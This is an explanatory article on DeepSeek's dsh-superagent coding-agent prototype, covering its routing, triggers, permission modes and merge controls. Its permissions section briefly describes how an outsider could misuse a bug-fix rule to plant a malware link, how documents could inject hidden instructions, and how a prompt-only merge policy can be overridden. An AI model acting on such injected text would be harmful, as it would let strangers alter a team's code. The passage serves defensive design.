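# DeepSeek's dsh-superagent: a coding agent that takes work from GitHub and team chats

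## What DeepSeek released and what it builds on

dsh-superagent is an open-source research prototype of a coding agent, which is software that uses a language model to read, write and test program code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published it on 31 October 2026 along with a long article about the design, which the company calls a Super-agent. Most coding agents sit in a window and wait for someone to type an instruction. DeepSeek wants an agent that stays on all the time, takes work from the places where a development team already talks, and runs several jobs at once without anyone having to keep track of them.

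The company already runs a version of this in-house. *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026), an article from the technology site 爱范儿, describes a case in which developers were discussing a bug in a group chat. None of them had addressed the agent, but the team had set a standing policy for that chat, "silently reproduce and fix". Under this policy, the agent tries in the background to reproduce a reported bug and find its cause, and it comes forward only if the bug is real and fairly simple to fix. The developers were still discussing what to do when the agent submitted a pull request on GitHub, where the team keeps its code. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it enters the program.

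In a second episode, a developer settled on one approach in the chat and later asked for something different in a GitHub comment. The agent followed the task from the chat to GitHub and changed its approach. DeepSeek chose the screenshots of both episodes, so they show that the agent can do this but not how often it fails.

### The release

DeepSeek's Harness team published the article on its WeChat account on the evening of Saturday 31 October. Its Chinese title translates as "Super-agent design exploration: towards a more autonomous agent system". The team put the code on GitHub at the same time, under the name dsh-superagent-prototype. Chinese outlets covered the release that evening. 爱范儿 had a report up at 21:59, and 东方财富网's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026) had the full text online by 22:35. International coverage followed on 1 and 2 November. Much of it followed Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops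 Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026), which presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's Claude Code.

The code carries the MIT licence, so anyone may use, change and redistribute it as long as they keep the copyright notice. The agent serves only one GitHub repository, which stores a project's code and history. A team can also connect it to Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app. In *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats*, Constantin (2026) described how an approved person asks for work, the agent opens a task and handles it separately from its other tasks, and the reply arrives in the original conversation, for example as a pull request. A web panel lists anything that needs a human.

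### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. The software around it that does those things is the harness. DeepSeek's formula for the relationship is Model + Harness = Agent, as quoted by the technology outlet 光子星球 in *DeepSeek Harness，“杀死”Agent黑箱* (2026).

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The harness sends the model this request and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, such as one to run the test. The harness checks the call against its permissions, runs the test and adds the output to the conversation. The model uses that output to generate the next call, perhaps to open the file where the error arose. Later calls might edit the file and rerun the test. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool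 call. Engineers call this a ReAct loop, from "reasoning" and "acting".

A real harness has more parts than this sketch. An article on Habr, a Russian technology site, lists the layers between the user and the files in DeepSeek's harness: session management, the loop itself, prompt and tool assembly, an adapter for the model, tool-call interpretation, and then permissions and a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage a bad command can do.

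Everything that passes through the loop accumulates in a session, which is one continuous run of the model with its own context, like a single chat window. If the model works out in one session why a test keeps failing, the next session won't have that finding unless somebody carries it over. As 字母榜's *详解Super Agent* (2026) put it, only the human who opened all the windows has the whole picture. The Harness team has observed that people can usually keep up with only three to five active sessions.

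The ordinary ReAct loop also has two limits. It works step by step, so the session may not respond to new instructions while a slow test runs. And if the loop runs on a developer's laptop, the work stops when the laptop goes offline. Connecting such an agent to a chat app would let it receive messages, but the Harness team thinks these limits would remain and people would have to do a lot of maintenance to work around them.

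### The Harness team and dsh

DeepSeek is known for its models, and the team behind the Super-agent is new. Cui Tianyi, a former quantitative trading specialist at Jane Street, joined in March 2026 to lead it. According to Chang's *DeepSeek's Harness team races to recruit talent in booming AI agent market*, Cui later wrote on X about an acute shortage of people and said he was interviewing candidates every day. The month before that post, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, disclosed that the team was building "CodeHarness from the ground up" and hinted that the work might lead to a product called DeepSeek Code.

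On the evening of 13 August 2026, DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, or dsh, as an open source developer preview and announced the official version of its V4 Pro model. Dsh is broader than a coding tool. A user installs Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript, types one command, and gets a web interface on their own machine. *DeepSeek正式开源Harness* (杨, 2026) describes a typical use in which the user hands over a project folder and the agent reads its structure and documentation, finds the relevant code, edits it and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try again, so the user doesn't have to copy code and errors back and forth.

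dsh is designed so that everything is a plugin. DeepSeek says the parts a developer can swap by changing the configuration, without editing the source code, include models, tools, sessions, sandboxes, storage, scheduling, the user interface and even the agent loop. At the centre, a small kernel called Cordis loads and unloads plugins and tracks the dependencies between them.

Swapping parts in a running system is hard because a plugin leaves traces. It may have opened a connection or registered a command, and other plugins may have come to rely on it. The design of Cordis comes from joint work by Peking University and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's README for dsh refers readers to a paper on it, *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*. According to 光子星球, "temporal" refers to removing components and "spatial" to the dependencies between them. The system records each side effect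 as a component loads, so that it can undo all of them when the component is removed. Each component also declares what it needs, and the runtime switches it on or off as those dependencies become available or disappear. In theory, this is a sensible foundation for an agent that should stay up for weeks while people change its tools.

For anyone who has to judge the agent afterwards, a more important feature is the log that dsh keeps of each session, which it can add to but not rewrite. The log holds everything the model received or produced, including the standing instructions, the reasoning, each tool call and its result, and any text that other parts of the system inserted. A developer can search it, resume a session from it, or branch off from an earlier point.

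dsh is unfinished, and DeepSeek says so in capital letters: the README warns of changes that will break compatibility. By November Constantin was describing it as a public preview that also handled documents and spreadsheets. Amplifying's *deepseek harness* page, which tracks coding agents, gives DeepSeek's own figures for 4 November as 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 plugins from third parties. Those numbers belong to dsh as a whole and include uses other than coding. They give no indication of how many teams run the Super-agent prototype, which is an add-on: TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026) calls it a bundle for DeepSeek Harness. A team that installs it is therefore relying on one experimental program on top of another.

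### The article, the internal instance and the public code

"Super-agent" has become the name for three different things, and a good deal of the coverage runs them together.

The design article is a proposal. The Harness team states at the top that it is discussing architectural ideas for engineering practice, not introducing existing features of dsh. The article covers personal assistants as well as software teams, and its examples of events that could trigger an agent include emails and calendar reminders.

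DeepSeek also runs an internal instance for its own developers. It runs continuously, and its daily work includes reproducing and fixing bugs, responding to code reviews and helping to develop dsh itself. Both episodes at the start of this section come from this instance. Outsiders cannot inspect it, so they depend on what DeepSeek has chosen to publish.

The public prototype is the only one of the three that anyone can download. In its README, the introductory file in the repository, DeepSeek calls it a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product". The code grew out of the team's daily development work, but it differs from the internal version and does not yet include some of the ideas in the article. DeepSeek also says in the README that coding agents wrote much of the code and that users should expect bugs, which is a reason to read the code before giving the prototype access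 to an important repository.

The public code differs in practice from DeepSeek's internal instance. Bloomberg, citing the WeChat post, reported that the new open-source offering can monitor developers' group chats and suggest solutions without being asked, but that part of the post describes the internal instance. The public code can also take on work that nobody explicitly requested, but not by default. *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prototype's default is only to assess such requests and record which ones it would have accepted. To get anything like the episode in the group chat, a team would have to connect Feishu, write a rule that covers bug reports, and switch the agent to its automatic mode. Even then, the team would be running different code from DeepSeek's internal instance.

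Some of the Chinese coverage was more careful on this point. 字母榜 told readers not to mistake the prototype for the complete Super-agent, and 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, called the release closer to a new way of thinking than to a new product. But the financial news outlet Yicai introduced the article's full text by announcing that the team had "broken through" the limits of existing agents, directly above the team's own statement that it was exploring ideas.

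dsh itself adds a further complication, because parts of the design live there and not in the prototype's own code. One example is a version of the ReAct loop that moves slow jobs into the background so that the session can keep taking messages. The Harness team has built this into dsh but has not switched it on by default. So when somebody reports that "the Super-agent" has a certain feature, it is worth asking whether the feature is an idea in the article, something DeepSeek uses internally, or something in the public code, and in the last case whether it is on.

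### The four properties of a Super-agent

The design article defines a Super-agent by four properties.

- **Continuous:** a user who moves between a chat and a GitHub comment always seems to be dealing with one and the same agent, and never has to wonder which session contains which piece of information.
- **Efficient:** the agent responds quickly, works on several complex tasks in parallel, and takes the next instruction before it has finished the last.
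- **Proactive:** it watches events in its surroundings and starts on those worth handling, and otherwise stays quiet.
- **Persistent:** it is always online, has access to the user's real working environment, and recovers by itself when something fails.

Each of these properties is achievable on its own, but combining them is difficult, especially the first two, which conflict. A single session that handles every event has all the context, but it does one thing at a time and mixes up the details of different tasks. Starting a fresh session for each event is faster, but the sessions lack a shared view and may all start replying to people at once. The team concludes that a single ReAct loop cannot support all four properties.

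Its answer has five parts. A permanent session, the router, communicates with people and assigns tasks to separate sessions, the workers. The system responds to events such as chat messages and test results instead of typed prompts. Interaction with people is a distinct part of the design, so that they can give new instructions while work is under way. The agent's loop, its stored records and the machine that holds the code are kept separate, so that one can fail without destroying the others. An independent process, the watchdog, checks whether tasks are progressing and tries to repair those that are stuck.

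Little of this is new in computing. 钱, 张 and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI* that the team acknowledges it offers no new theory and has applied classic ideas from computer systems, such as task scheduling and the separation of storage from computation, to agents. The team also claims that anyone who builds an agent that is always online and handles many events at once may well arrive at a similar architecture. That is plausible for the split between coordinating and executing, since operating systems and server software faced the same trade-off long ago. But an operating system's scheduler follows fixed rules, while the router is a language model that has to judge whether an offhand remark in a chat calls for any work.

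## Turning chat messages and GitHub events into tasks

In a Super-agent, events in the agent's surroundings replace the typed prompt. The Harness team calls these events triggers. In the design article, the team lists group chat messages, emails, calendar reminders, code review comments and automated test results. Many development teams run such tests on a server whenever someone submits a change, a practice known as continuous integration, or CI.

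Someone who types a prompt wants the agent to do something, but a chat message or GitHub event that triggers the agent may not be a request, or may be meant for someone else. A line in a group chat could be a bug report, a joke about an old bug or the answer to yesterday's question, and its author probably wasn't thinking of the agent. So the system first has to work out whether there is anything to do.

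The team describes the events as semi-structured, which makes them somewhat easier to turn into tasks. Each event combines fixed fields, such as the sender, chat group or pull request, with free text. An ordinary program can check the fields, but interpreting the text mostly requires a language model.

The public prototype accepts a narrower range of triggers than the design article covers. It receives chat messages, GitHub comments, and issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests) through GitHub and, optionally, Feishu, the two channels that TechNode names. Email and calendar reminders appear only in the design article. GitHub can show test results next to a pull request, but the accounts of the prototype are about requests that people make, so it is unclear whether a failed test can start a task by itself. A team that wants this would need to check the code.

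### The two-stage filter

Most of what an agent receives from a real team chat needs no action. As a rough guide, about 20 of the roughly 300 simulated messages in DeepSeek's own experiment were requests for work, according to 钱 and colleagues. The Harness team considers it too slow and expensive to have a large model judge every event from scratch, so it puts a program in front of the model.

The program looks only at the fields. According to 李's close retelling of the design article, it checks where the event came from, which group it belongs to, and whether the sender, human or bot, is on a list. For each source, the team can configure the program to ignore it, respond only to explicit requests (such as a permitted user mentioning the agent by name), or treat its events as candidates.

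The candidates go to a language model, along with some context and the team's policies. A policy is an instruction written in plain language in a prompt, such as to look into bug reports from a certain group. The model judges whether any policy calls for action on the message. If so, the router gives the task to a worker.

The public prototype also has both stages. Testers at the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 read the source code module by module and found the filter, among other parts of the design. The site published their hands-on test, *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, on 1 December 2026.

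The idea comes from computer systems, where engineers often build a fast path for routine cases and a slow path for the rest. Code is quick and nearly free, but it can only apply conditions that someone has spelled out, whereas a model can handle a sentence nobody anticipated but costs more to run. The team advises moving a judgement into code once it has become clear, stable and frequent. For instance, if the model keeps rejecting the same "build finished" notice from a bot, the team can add a rule to ignore that bot.

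The code check costs almost nothing to run, so if one message in five passes it, the team pays for about a fifth of the model calls it would otherwise need. Running the model first could let the same messages through, but the model would have to read all of them. Running the code check first also gets real bug reports to the model sooner, because fewer irrelevant messages are ahead of them in the queue.

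When the agent should respond only to explicit requests, the program can drop all other messages before the model reads them. But when the agent should notice bugs that nobody has reported to it, the model has to read nearly every message from permitted people, because any of them might contain one. The filter therefore saves least in chats where the agent is supposed to show initiative, which is a reason to turn on policies that call for initiative in a group for bug reports and leave them off in general chat.

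### Missed bugs and false alarms

The program makes predictable mistakes. If a team has told it to ignore bots, and a crash-reporting bot posts the first sign of a serious fault, the message never reaches the model. The same happens to messages from a customer support colleague whom nobody has put on the list. Once someone spots the problem, changing a setting fixes it for good. Letting too much through is a milder mistake, since each irrelevant message uses only one model call.

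The model's mistakes are harder to predict. "Export feels slow today" may be small talk or the first report of a real defect. A developer might describe a bug that a colleague has already fixed, or wonder what would happen if a function failed, and the model could mistake either for a new report. Because the policies are written in ordinary language, a team can change the agent's behaviour by editing a sentence, which 字母榜 counts as an advantage. But the team has to watch what the model does to learn exactly which messages the sentence covers.

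The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. If it replies in the chat, it interrupts everyone there, and Constantin notes DeepSeek's own warning that an agent acting for a whole team can waste the whole team's attention. If it only works in the background, the team loses tokens, the units in which providers bill model use. A missed bug can do far more harm than either, and it is harder to discover because the agent does nothing to draw attention to it.

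A team using the public prototype can inspect these judgements before the agent acts on them. Pogorelec reported that, by default, the prototype only records which unaddressed messages it would have accepted. The team can find false alarms by reading this list, but to find missed bugs, someone has to search the chat itself for reports that aren't on it.

Ordinary programming errors can also cause triggers to be lost, even when a user addresses the agent directly. 雷峰网 posted five issues on GitHub within six seconds, each describing one bug and mentioning the agent by name. Three minutes later, no worker had started and no error message had appeared. GitHub had the notifications, and the prototype's database showed that the prototype had read the issues.

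The testers found the cause in the source code. The prototype checks GitHub for notifications every 60 seconds and accepts an issue only if it was created after the previous check started. But GitHub's notification of a mention appears about 20 seconds after the issue does; in this test it took 22. Suppose the prototype checks at 12:01:00 and 12:02:00, and a user posts an issue at 12:00:50. The notification hasn't appeared by the first check. It has appeared by the second, but the prototype skips the issue because it was created before the first check.

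Any issue posted in the last 20 seconds or so before a check falls into this gap. 雷峰网 estimates that this happens to about a third of issues posted at random times. The five test issues were posted so close together that they all fell into the gap. When the testers mentioned the agent again in a comment under each issue, just after a check had finished, all five became tasks.

Users had reported the fault on the day of release. On 3 November one of them offered a patch that rereads the last five minutes at every check and uses each trigger's ID to remove duplicates. That should work as long as GitHub's delay stays well under five minutes. When 雷峰网 published its test, other users had replied to these reports but nobody from DeepSeek had. Until a team installs a fix, it should wait for the agent to acknowledge each new issue and add a comment if it doesn't.

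### Speculative execution

The filter determines whether a trigger deserves any work, but not whether the work will turn out to be useful. To deal with that uncertainty, the Harness team borrows speculative execution from processor design. A processor often reaches a fork in a program before it has computed the value that determines which way to go. It predicts the direction and runs ahead, keeping the results provisional. This saves time when the prediction is right, and when it is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

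In the design article's version, the agent starts work in the background before anyone knows whether the result will be useful. It delivers the result if it is valuable and otherwise drops it. 爱范儿 retells an example in which a personal assistant agent receives a meeting invitation, checks the calendar, collects background material and drafts a reply, then waits for the user to confirm. If the user declines the meeting, the draft is wasted but does no harm.

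Researchers had already applied the same idea to agents, with a stricter test for keeping the results. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues present what they call a lossless framework for making agents faster, and cite speculative execution in microprocessors as an inspiration. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Beerel, 2026) describes a system in which a small, fast model guesses a large model's next several actions and carries them out on an isolated copy of the environment. If the large model's next tool call matches the first guess, the system adopts the remaining steps and their results. Compared with working step by step, this cut running time by 44.9% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, but slightly fewer tasks were completed. On a set of telecom support tasks, it cut running time by 18.59% with no overall loss of accuracy.

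In Beerel's system, someone has already asked for the task. The small model predicts only which tool calls the large model will make, and a program can check whether the calls match. DeepSeek's agent predicts whether anybody wants the task at all, which no simple comparison can confirm. Deciding whether a result is worth delivering is another judgement, so the method can't offer the guarantee that "lossless" suggests.

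If one background attempt in five leads to a pull request, the team also pays for the four that don't. That may still be worthwhile, because nobody has to read about those four. 字母榜 describes the whole design as using more tokens to save people's time and attention. This works only if discarded attempts leave nothing behind. An agent can delete an unused draft or an experimental code change, but it can't take back an email, so it needs a person's approval before doing anything irreversible in the background.

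### A bug report that nobody addressed to the agent

DeepSeek's "silently reproduce and fix" policy combines the filter with speculative execution. According to 爱范儿, the company set it up on the internal instance for a group of in-house users, and it applies when someone reports a bug or people discuss how to change something. In the group chat case, a pull request arrived while the developers were still talking.

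Suppose a developer writes in the group that something is broken, without mentioning the agent. The program checks the message's fields. If the group is set to explicit requests only, the program drops the message. If the group's unaddressed messages count as candidates, the model reads the message and judges whether it fits the policy. If it fits, the router assigns the matter to a worker.

The worker tries to reproduce the bug and, if it succeeds, looks for the cause and a fix. If it can't reproduce the bug, it stops and the agent says nothing. The agent also says nothing if the fix is complicated. If the fix is fairly simple, the agent submits a pull request, which a person reviews.

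Trying to reproduce a bug catches some of the filter's mistakes, because the worker can run the program and see whether it fails, while the model had only the wording of a chat message. If the model mistook a joke for a bug report, the worker will probably find nothing to reproduce, and the group never hears of the mistake. But some real bugs appear only on one person's machine or once in a hundred runs, and the worker may give up on those. It may also reproduce and "fix" behaviour that a user disliked but the developers intended, which the reviewer then has to catch.

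Requiring a simple fix keeps the pull requests short enough to review quickly and restricts the agent to bugs it has a good chance of fixing correctly. 字母榜 contrasts this with an ordinary agent, which sends updates most teams would rather not receive. It announces that it is analysing the problem, posts its progress ten minutes later, and after half an hour reports that it couldn't reproduce anything.

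Still, this silence can lead developers to duplicate the agent's work. Suppose the worker reproduces a serious bug and traces it to its cause, but the fix would touch a dozen files. Under the policy as DeepSeek describes it, the group learns none of this, and a developer may spend an afternoon finding the same cause again. The agent also doesn't announce when it starts, so a colleague may be writing the same fix at the same time. A team that writes its own policy could ask for a short note whenever the agent has confirmed a bug but not fixed it. The group would get a few more messages, but they would be about the bugs where help is most welcome.

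### A plan that changed on GitHub

In DeepSeek's other published example, plan A had been agreed in the chat, and a developer then replaced it with plan B in a comment on the GitHub pull request. 字母榜 combines the two examples into one story in which the agent picks up an unaddressed bug and someone then asks on GitHub for a different fix. The design article presents them as separate episodes with separate screenshots, so they don't show the agent handling a change of plan on a task it started itself.

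The comment also triggers the system, but it presents a different problem from the message in the group chat. It belongs to the pull request of a task already under way, so the program can pass it directly to the worker. The worker then has to understand what the comment changes. "Let's do B instead" makes little sense to an agent that doesn't know about A, and the discussion of A took place in a different app.

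The wording can also be less clear than in DeepSeek's example. "B would have been nicer" might be an instruction or just a regret, and a worker that takes it as an instruction may throw away finished work. Colleagues who agreed to plan A in the chat may also never see the comment on GitHub, so it would help if the agent confirmed such changes where they can read them. The public prototype did not do this reliably in 雷峰网's test. It could take up changes in the middle of a task, but it didn't reply to them or ask any questions.

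## Controlling who can ask for work and who merges it

An agent with write access to a repository could change the code for anyone who messages it, including people without write access. DeepSeek limits this in the public prototype. According to the project's philosophy document, which Constantin cites, the agent acts only when someone asks it to or when one of the team's own rules allows it. To set this up, a team lists the allowed users, decides whether to open any chats or parts of GitHub to everyone in them, writes rules for work that nobody requests, and chooses a mode.

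### Allowed users and open scopes

The agent first needs a GitHub account. AI信息Gap's *DeepSeek「超级智能体」，我真养上了！没人 @ 自动干活，附保姆级教程* (2026), a hands-on tutorial, advises registering a separate one, because all the agent's comments and pull requests appear under the account it uses. If the agent used a person's own account, it would also have that person's rights on GitHub. GitHub permits one free machine account for automated tasks alongside a free personal account. The tutorial adds the new account to a test repository, a small note-taking app, with write access. 雷峰网's testers also registered a separate GitHub account, and they gave the agent its own ordinary user account on the computer.

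The person installing dsh chooses which accounts may assign work, whether to connect Feishu, and whether to merge changes automatically. An allowed user can then start a task by mentioning the agent.

A team can also open what Pogorelec calls a chat or GitHub scope. Anyone in an open scope can request work by mentioning the agent, even if they aren't on the list. In a large developers' group, this saves the work of maintaining the list, but whoever can add people to the group also decides who may use the agent. On a public repository, where any GitHub user can normally post an issue, an open scope might let strangers request work. A team that isn't sure can start with the list and add names as people ask.

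The list limits who can ask for work, but not how much work they can ask for. AI信息Gap mentioned the agent in a request for an entire account system, with WeChat login and notes synced to the cloud, and expected it to ask questions first. Instead, the agent acknowledged the request and started work, and 14 minutes later it had pushed a branch of new code. When the author commented that the job could wait, the agent stopped within about 20 seconds, before opening a pull request. The prototype runs three tasks at once by default, so three requests of this size from an open chat could keep everyone else waiting.

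### Rules for unrequested work

The agent can start a task that nobody requested only if a written rule covers it, and 字母榜 stresses that the team has to write the rule beforehand. These rules are the prototype's version of the policies in the design article.

The public prototype comes with two policies, one for typos and one for styling. AI信息Gap found that DeepSeek's "silently reproduce and fix" policy isn't included, so the tutorial offers its own version. In the web panel, the user enters a name for the policy and a condition for accepting work. The tutorial's condition covers reports of a specific functional bug that don't mention the agent. Under this policy, the agent should reproduce the bug in the background without announcing that it has started. If the bug occurs reliably and the fix touches only one or two files, the agent submits a pull request with a test, then posts one sentence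 and the link in the original discussion. If it can't reproduce the bug, the report is too vague, or the fix needs a product decision, it stops and posts nothing.

Much of this text consists of instructions for doing the job rather than conditions for accepting it. In two trials, the agent followed those instructions too. It answered a clear bug report after 6 minutes and 55 seconds with one sentence and a link. The other report was vague: saving had failed once that afternoon and worked again after a refresh. The agent investigated for 4 minutes and 43 seconds, couldn't reproduce the fault, and left no reply. The panel listed the task as needing no action and gave the reason, so anyone can look up why a report went unanswered.

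Two trials are too few to show how reliably the agent follows such a rule. But the limit of one or two files is a good idea for any team writing its own rule, because a reviewer can check it more easily than a phrase like "fairly simple".

### The default mode and auto mode

In its default mode, the prototype carries out explicit requests, such as a mention of the agent by an allowed user, and only observes the rest. Pogorelec's examples of the rest are messages that don't address the agent, messages from bots, and follow-ups from people who aren't on the list of allowed users. The prototype records which of these the agent would have accepted, but accepts none of them. In auto mode, the agent can act on them.

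| Message | Default mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed user mentions the agent | Agent does the work | Agent does the work |
| Anyone in an open scope mentions the agent | Agent does the work | Agent does the work |
| A message doesn't address the agent | Prototype assesses and records it | Agent does the work if a written rule covers it |
| A bot posts a message | Prototype assesses and records it | Agent does the work if a written rule covers it |
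| An unlisted person posts a follow-up | Prototype assesses and records it | Agent does the work if a written rule covers it |

The entries for bots and unlisted people in auto mode follow from DeepSeek's principle that unrequested work needs a rule. AI信息Gap's trials of auto mode didn't test these entries, because the author wrote all the issues.

The restriction on follow-ups stops unlisted users from changing a task that an allowed user started. Without it, anyone able to comment on the task could redirect it, and the list would control only who can send the first message. For example, after an allowed user asked for a fix, an unlisted colleague could comment under the pull request and have the agent rename a function too.

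Even in the default mode, the prototype records nothing from a source until someone switches that source on, so an empty record may only mean that nobody has done so. AI信息Gap had to switch on two settings in the panel, one for new issues in the repository and one for comments. The change took effect at the prototype's next check of GitHub, up to a minute later. The author posted an issue before that check and waited eight minutes for a reaction, but the prototype had skipped the issue and the panel showed no trace of it.

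Once the settings were active, the author posted two issues without mentioning the agent. One reported a typo on a button. The panel showed it as ignored, with the matching rule, "Copy fixes", and a note that the agent could have taken it but was only observing. The other complained that a page's colours were rather ugly. The agent would have ignored that one in any mode, on the grounds that it was a matter of taste with no clear direction and that product and design staff should decide on a new colour scheme. The panel lists such rejections with their reasons, so a reviewer can check for missed bugs as well as false alarms, at least among the messages that reached the model.

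The author then switched to auto mode and reported another typo. The agent replied after 49 seconds and submitted a pull request in under two minutes. It had changed one line, the automated tests passed, and the model calls cost 0.04 yuan.

Pogorelec reports that DeepSeek advises switching to auto only after reviewing the records. A wrong decision in the default mode only adds a bad entry to a list, but in auto mode it can lead to a pull request that somebody has to read. A reviewer needs to check a fair number of entries to be confident, though. If 30 would-be acceptances contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%, by a common statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. After 100 without a mistake, the limit is about 3%.

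The team should also write its rules before it starts observing. The two built-in rules don't let the agent accept an ordinary bug report, so records made with only those rules can't show how well it would apply a bug rule added later. AI信息Gap added the silent bug rule after switching to auto, so the first report that matched it led straight to real work. That is fine in a test repository, but in one that matters it would be safer to go back to observing whenever a rule changes. The records also show only which work the agent would have accepted, so the team can't judge the quality of its fixes until it makes some.

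### "Without being summoned"

Because of these defaults, some press descriptions don't fit a fresh installation. Bloomberg's phrase "without being summoned" applies to DeepSeek's internal instance, as 雷峰网's testers concluded after reading the source code. Smith (2026), in *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, wrote that the public prototype "can initiate bug fixes without direct prompting", but that is true only after a team has changed the settings. If the team selects auto mode, the agent will fix typos and styling without being asked, but the team must also write a rule before it will do the same for bugs.

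AI信息Gap's silent bug fix is an example of the prototype working this way. But the tutorial's examples all come from GitHub, so they don't show the public code picking up a bug from a Feishu chat. Even in auto mode, the agent acts on permission the team gave in advance. A fresh installation is therefore much less risky than the coverage suggests, and it becomes riskier only as the team changes the settings.

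### Why the host enforces the lists

The host is the ordinary program that runs the agents. Pogorelec reports that the host enforces the lists and rules, so a message, comment or quoted document can't expand what the agent may do.

The host decides whether to accept a request by comparing the sender's account with the list of allowed users in the settings. Suppose someone pastes meeting notes into an issue, and the notes say that all contractors may now assign work to the agent. A language model might believe the notes, because it receives both instructions and quoted material as text. But the notes don't change the list, so somebody has to edit the settings before the contractors can assign work. Signing a message with a colleague's name shouldn't work either, because GitHub and Feishu supply the sender's identity separately from the text. However, someone who takes over an allowed user's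 account has that user's permissions.

Anthropic makes the same separation in Claude Code. According to its documentation, the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do. For example, a user can forbid commands that begin with "rm", which deletes files on many systems. The model can still attempt such a command, but the program blocks it.

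The host can reliably check whether an account is on a list. Deciding whether a written rule covers a message takes interpretation, and the reasons in AI信息Gap's panel show that the model does this. In auto mode, an outsider therefore can't create a new permission but may be able to exploit an existing one. If the prototype accepts unaddressed issues from outsiders, an outsider could report a "typo" in a download link and supply an address that leads to malware. The agent might accept this as a typo fix, and the reviewer would have to notice the problem.

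The list also doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which a document that an allowed user asks the agent to read contains hidden instructions. 雷峰网 tested the prototype's permission controls and found gaps. Users can change rules and modes from the web panel, so a team should be as careful about who can open the panel as about who is on the list.

### Who merges the code

Merging puts a pull request's changes into the main version of the program. In AI信息Gap's trial, the agent left merging to the author, and each task closed automatically once the author merged the change.

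If someone turns on auto-merge for a pull request, GitHub merges it as soon as it passes the required reviews and tests. In the public prototype, a prompt called "Delivery requirements" controls whether the agent uses this feature. Pogorelec reports that the agent leaves auto-merge off for its own account by default, because GitHub would otherwise name that account as the one that merged the change. A person therefore has to merge the change, unless the team has specified a different account for merging in the prompt.

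This attribution matters when something goes wrong. If the agent turned on auto-merge and a developer later approved the change, GitHub would record the agent as having merged it. If the change broke the program a month later, a colleague looking up who had merged it would find an account that nobody can hold responsible. If a developer had merged it instead, the colleague would find the person who decided to let it in. A team that names another account in the prompt should avoid using a developer's personal one, because GitHub would then credit that developer with merges they may never have looked at.

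The merge policy is weaker than the permission lists because it is only a prompt. Pogorelec notes that the host adds no merge logic, so it provides no second check if the model misinterprets the prompt or ignores it because of a misleading document. The agent's account needs write access to push its branches, and on GitHub write access normally includes the right to merge. If a team also allows auto-merge, runs the agent in auto mode and requires no review, a chat message could lead to a change in the main program that no one has looked at.

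A team can prevent this with GitHub's branch protection, which can require an approving review before any merge into an important branch. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, so with this rule on, the agent can't merge its own work alone, regardless of its prompt. The agent's account should have write access but no administrator rights, because administrators can often bypass the protection.

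## Dividing tasks among several agents

Once a request passes the filter and the permission checks, a session carries it out. The design article first describes two simple ways to arrange this, neither of which suits a busy team. For example, one developer might ask for a fix to the export function, another for a review of a pull request, and a third for a page of documentation.

A single session could account for the pull request's changes to the export function when fixing the export, but the documentation would have to wait. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), every file the model reads and every half-finished thought also stays in the session's context, which makes responses slower and more expensive. Three separate sessions would finish sooner, but the one fixing the export would have no information about the pull request, and all three might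 reply in the group chat.

In DeepSeek's design, the router keeps an overview of the work while the workers carry out the tasks. The team thinks the practice of making people manage sessions is largely left over from language model APIs.

### The router and the workers

New requests from every channel go to the router. If one developer asks in Feishu for a feature and another asks on GitHub to postpone it, the router receives both requests and the order in which they came.

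The router doesn't carry out tasks itself. According to the design article, it may not need Bash, the command line agents usually use to run programs. If the router ran a ten-minute test, everybody else's messages could have to wait until it finished. Without Bash, it can't start such a test, regardless of its prompt.

The router mostly makes short decisions about whether a message concerns an existing task and, if not, whether to start a new one. In the team's experience, these decisions are often easier than they look, and a lighter model is fast and accurate enough. Code quality depends on the workers, so they should get the strongest model and a full set of tools. Spending more on the workers seems sensible, but a wrong decision by the cheap router model can still give an expensive worker the wrong job. A team that uses a cheaper router model should check its assignments for a while before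 trusting them.

Workers report to the router instead of addressing people directly, which prevents several sessions from answering the same question in the chat. It also means the router passes on technical findings it didn't make. If a worker reports that the export works again except for files over two gigabytes, a careless summary could leave out the exception. A reviewer should therefore rely on the pull request rather than the message announcing it.

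DeepSeek chose the simplest version of this design for its own use, with one permanent session at the core of the router. The public prototype also starts separate workers, but it leaves out some of the article's ideas, so a team that depends on a particular mechanism should first check that the code includes it.

### Batching: several events in one call

Every new request goes through the router, but the Harness team found that it becomes a bottleneck less easily than expected, because events that arrive during one model call are batched into the next one.

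Suppose a call with one event lasts 4 seconds and each additional event adds half a second. A bug report arrives, the router starts a call, and four more messages come in before it finishes. Handling those messages one by one would take another 16 seconds. A single call for all four would take 5.5 seconds, or about 1.4 seconds per message.

Batching also keeps the queue from growing indefinitely. If messages kept arriving every 2 seconds, a router that handled them one at a time would fall further behind with each one. With the same invented numbers, a router that batches would settle at two or three messages per call, and each call would take a little under 5 seconds.

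Adding a few events lengthens the router's call only slightly, because a language model processes its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time, and the router's output is short. Nobody has to choose a batch size, because when the chat is quiet, no queue forms and each event gets its own call. 李 reports that batching cut the router's model time per decision from 6.4 to 1.6 seconds in DeepSeek's experiment.

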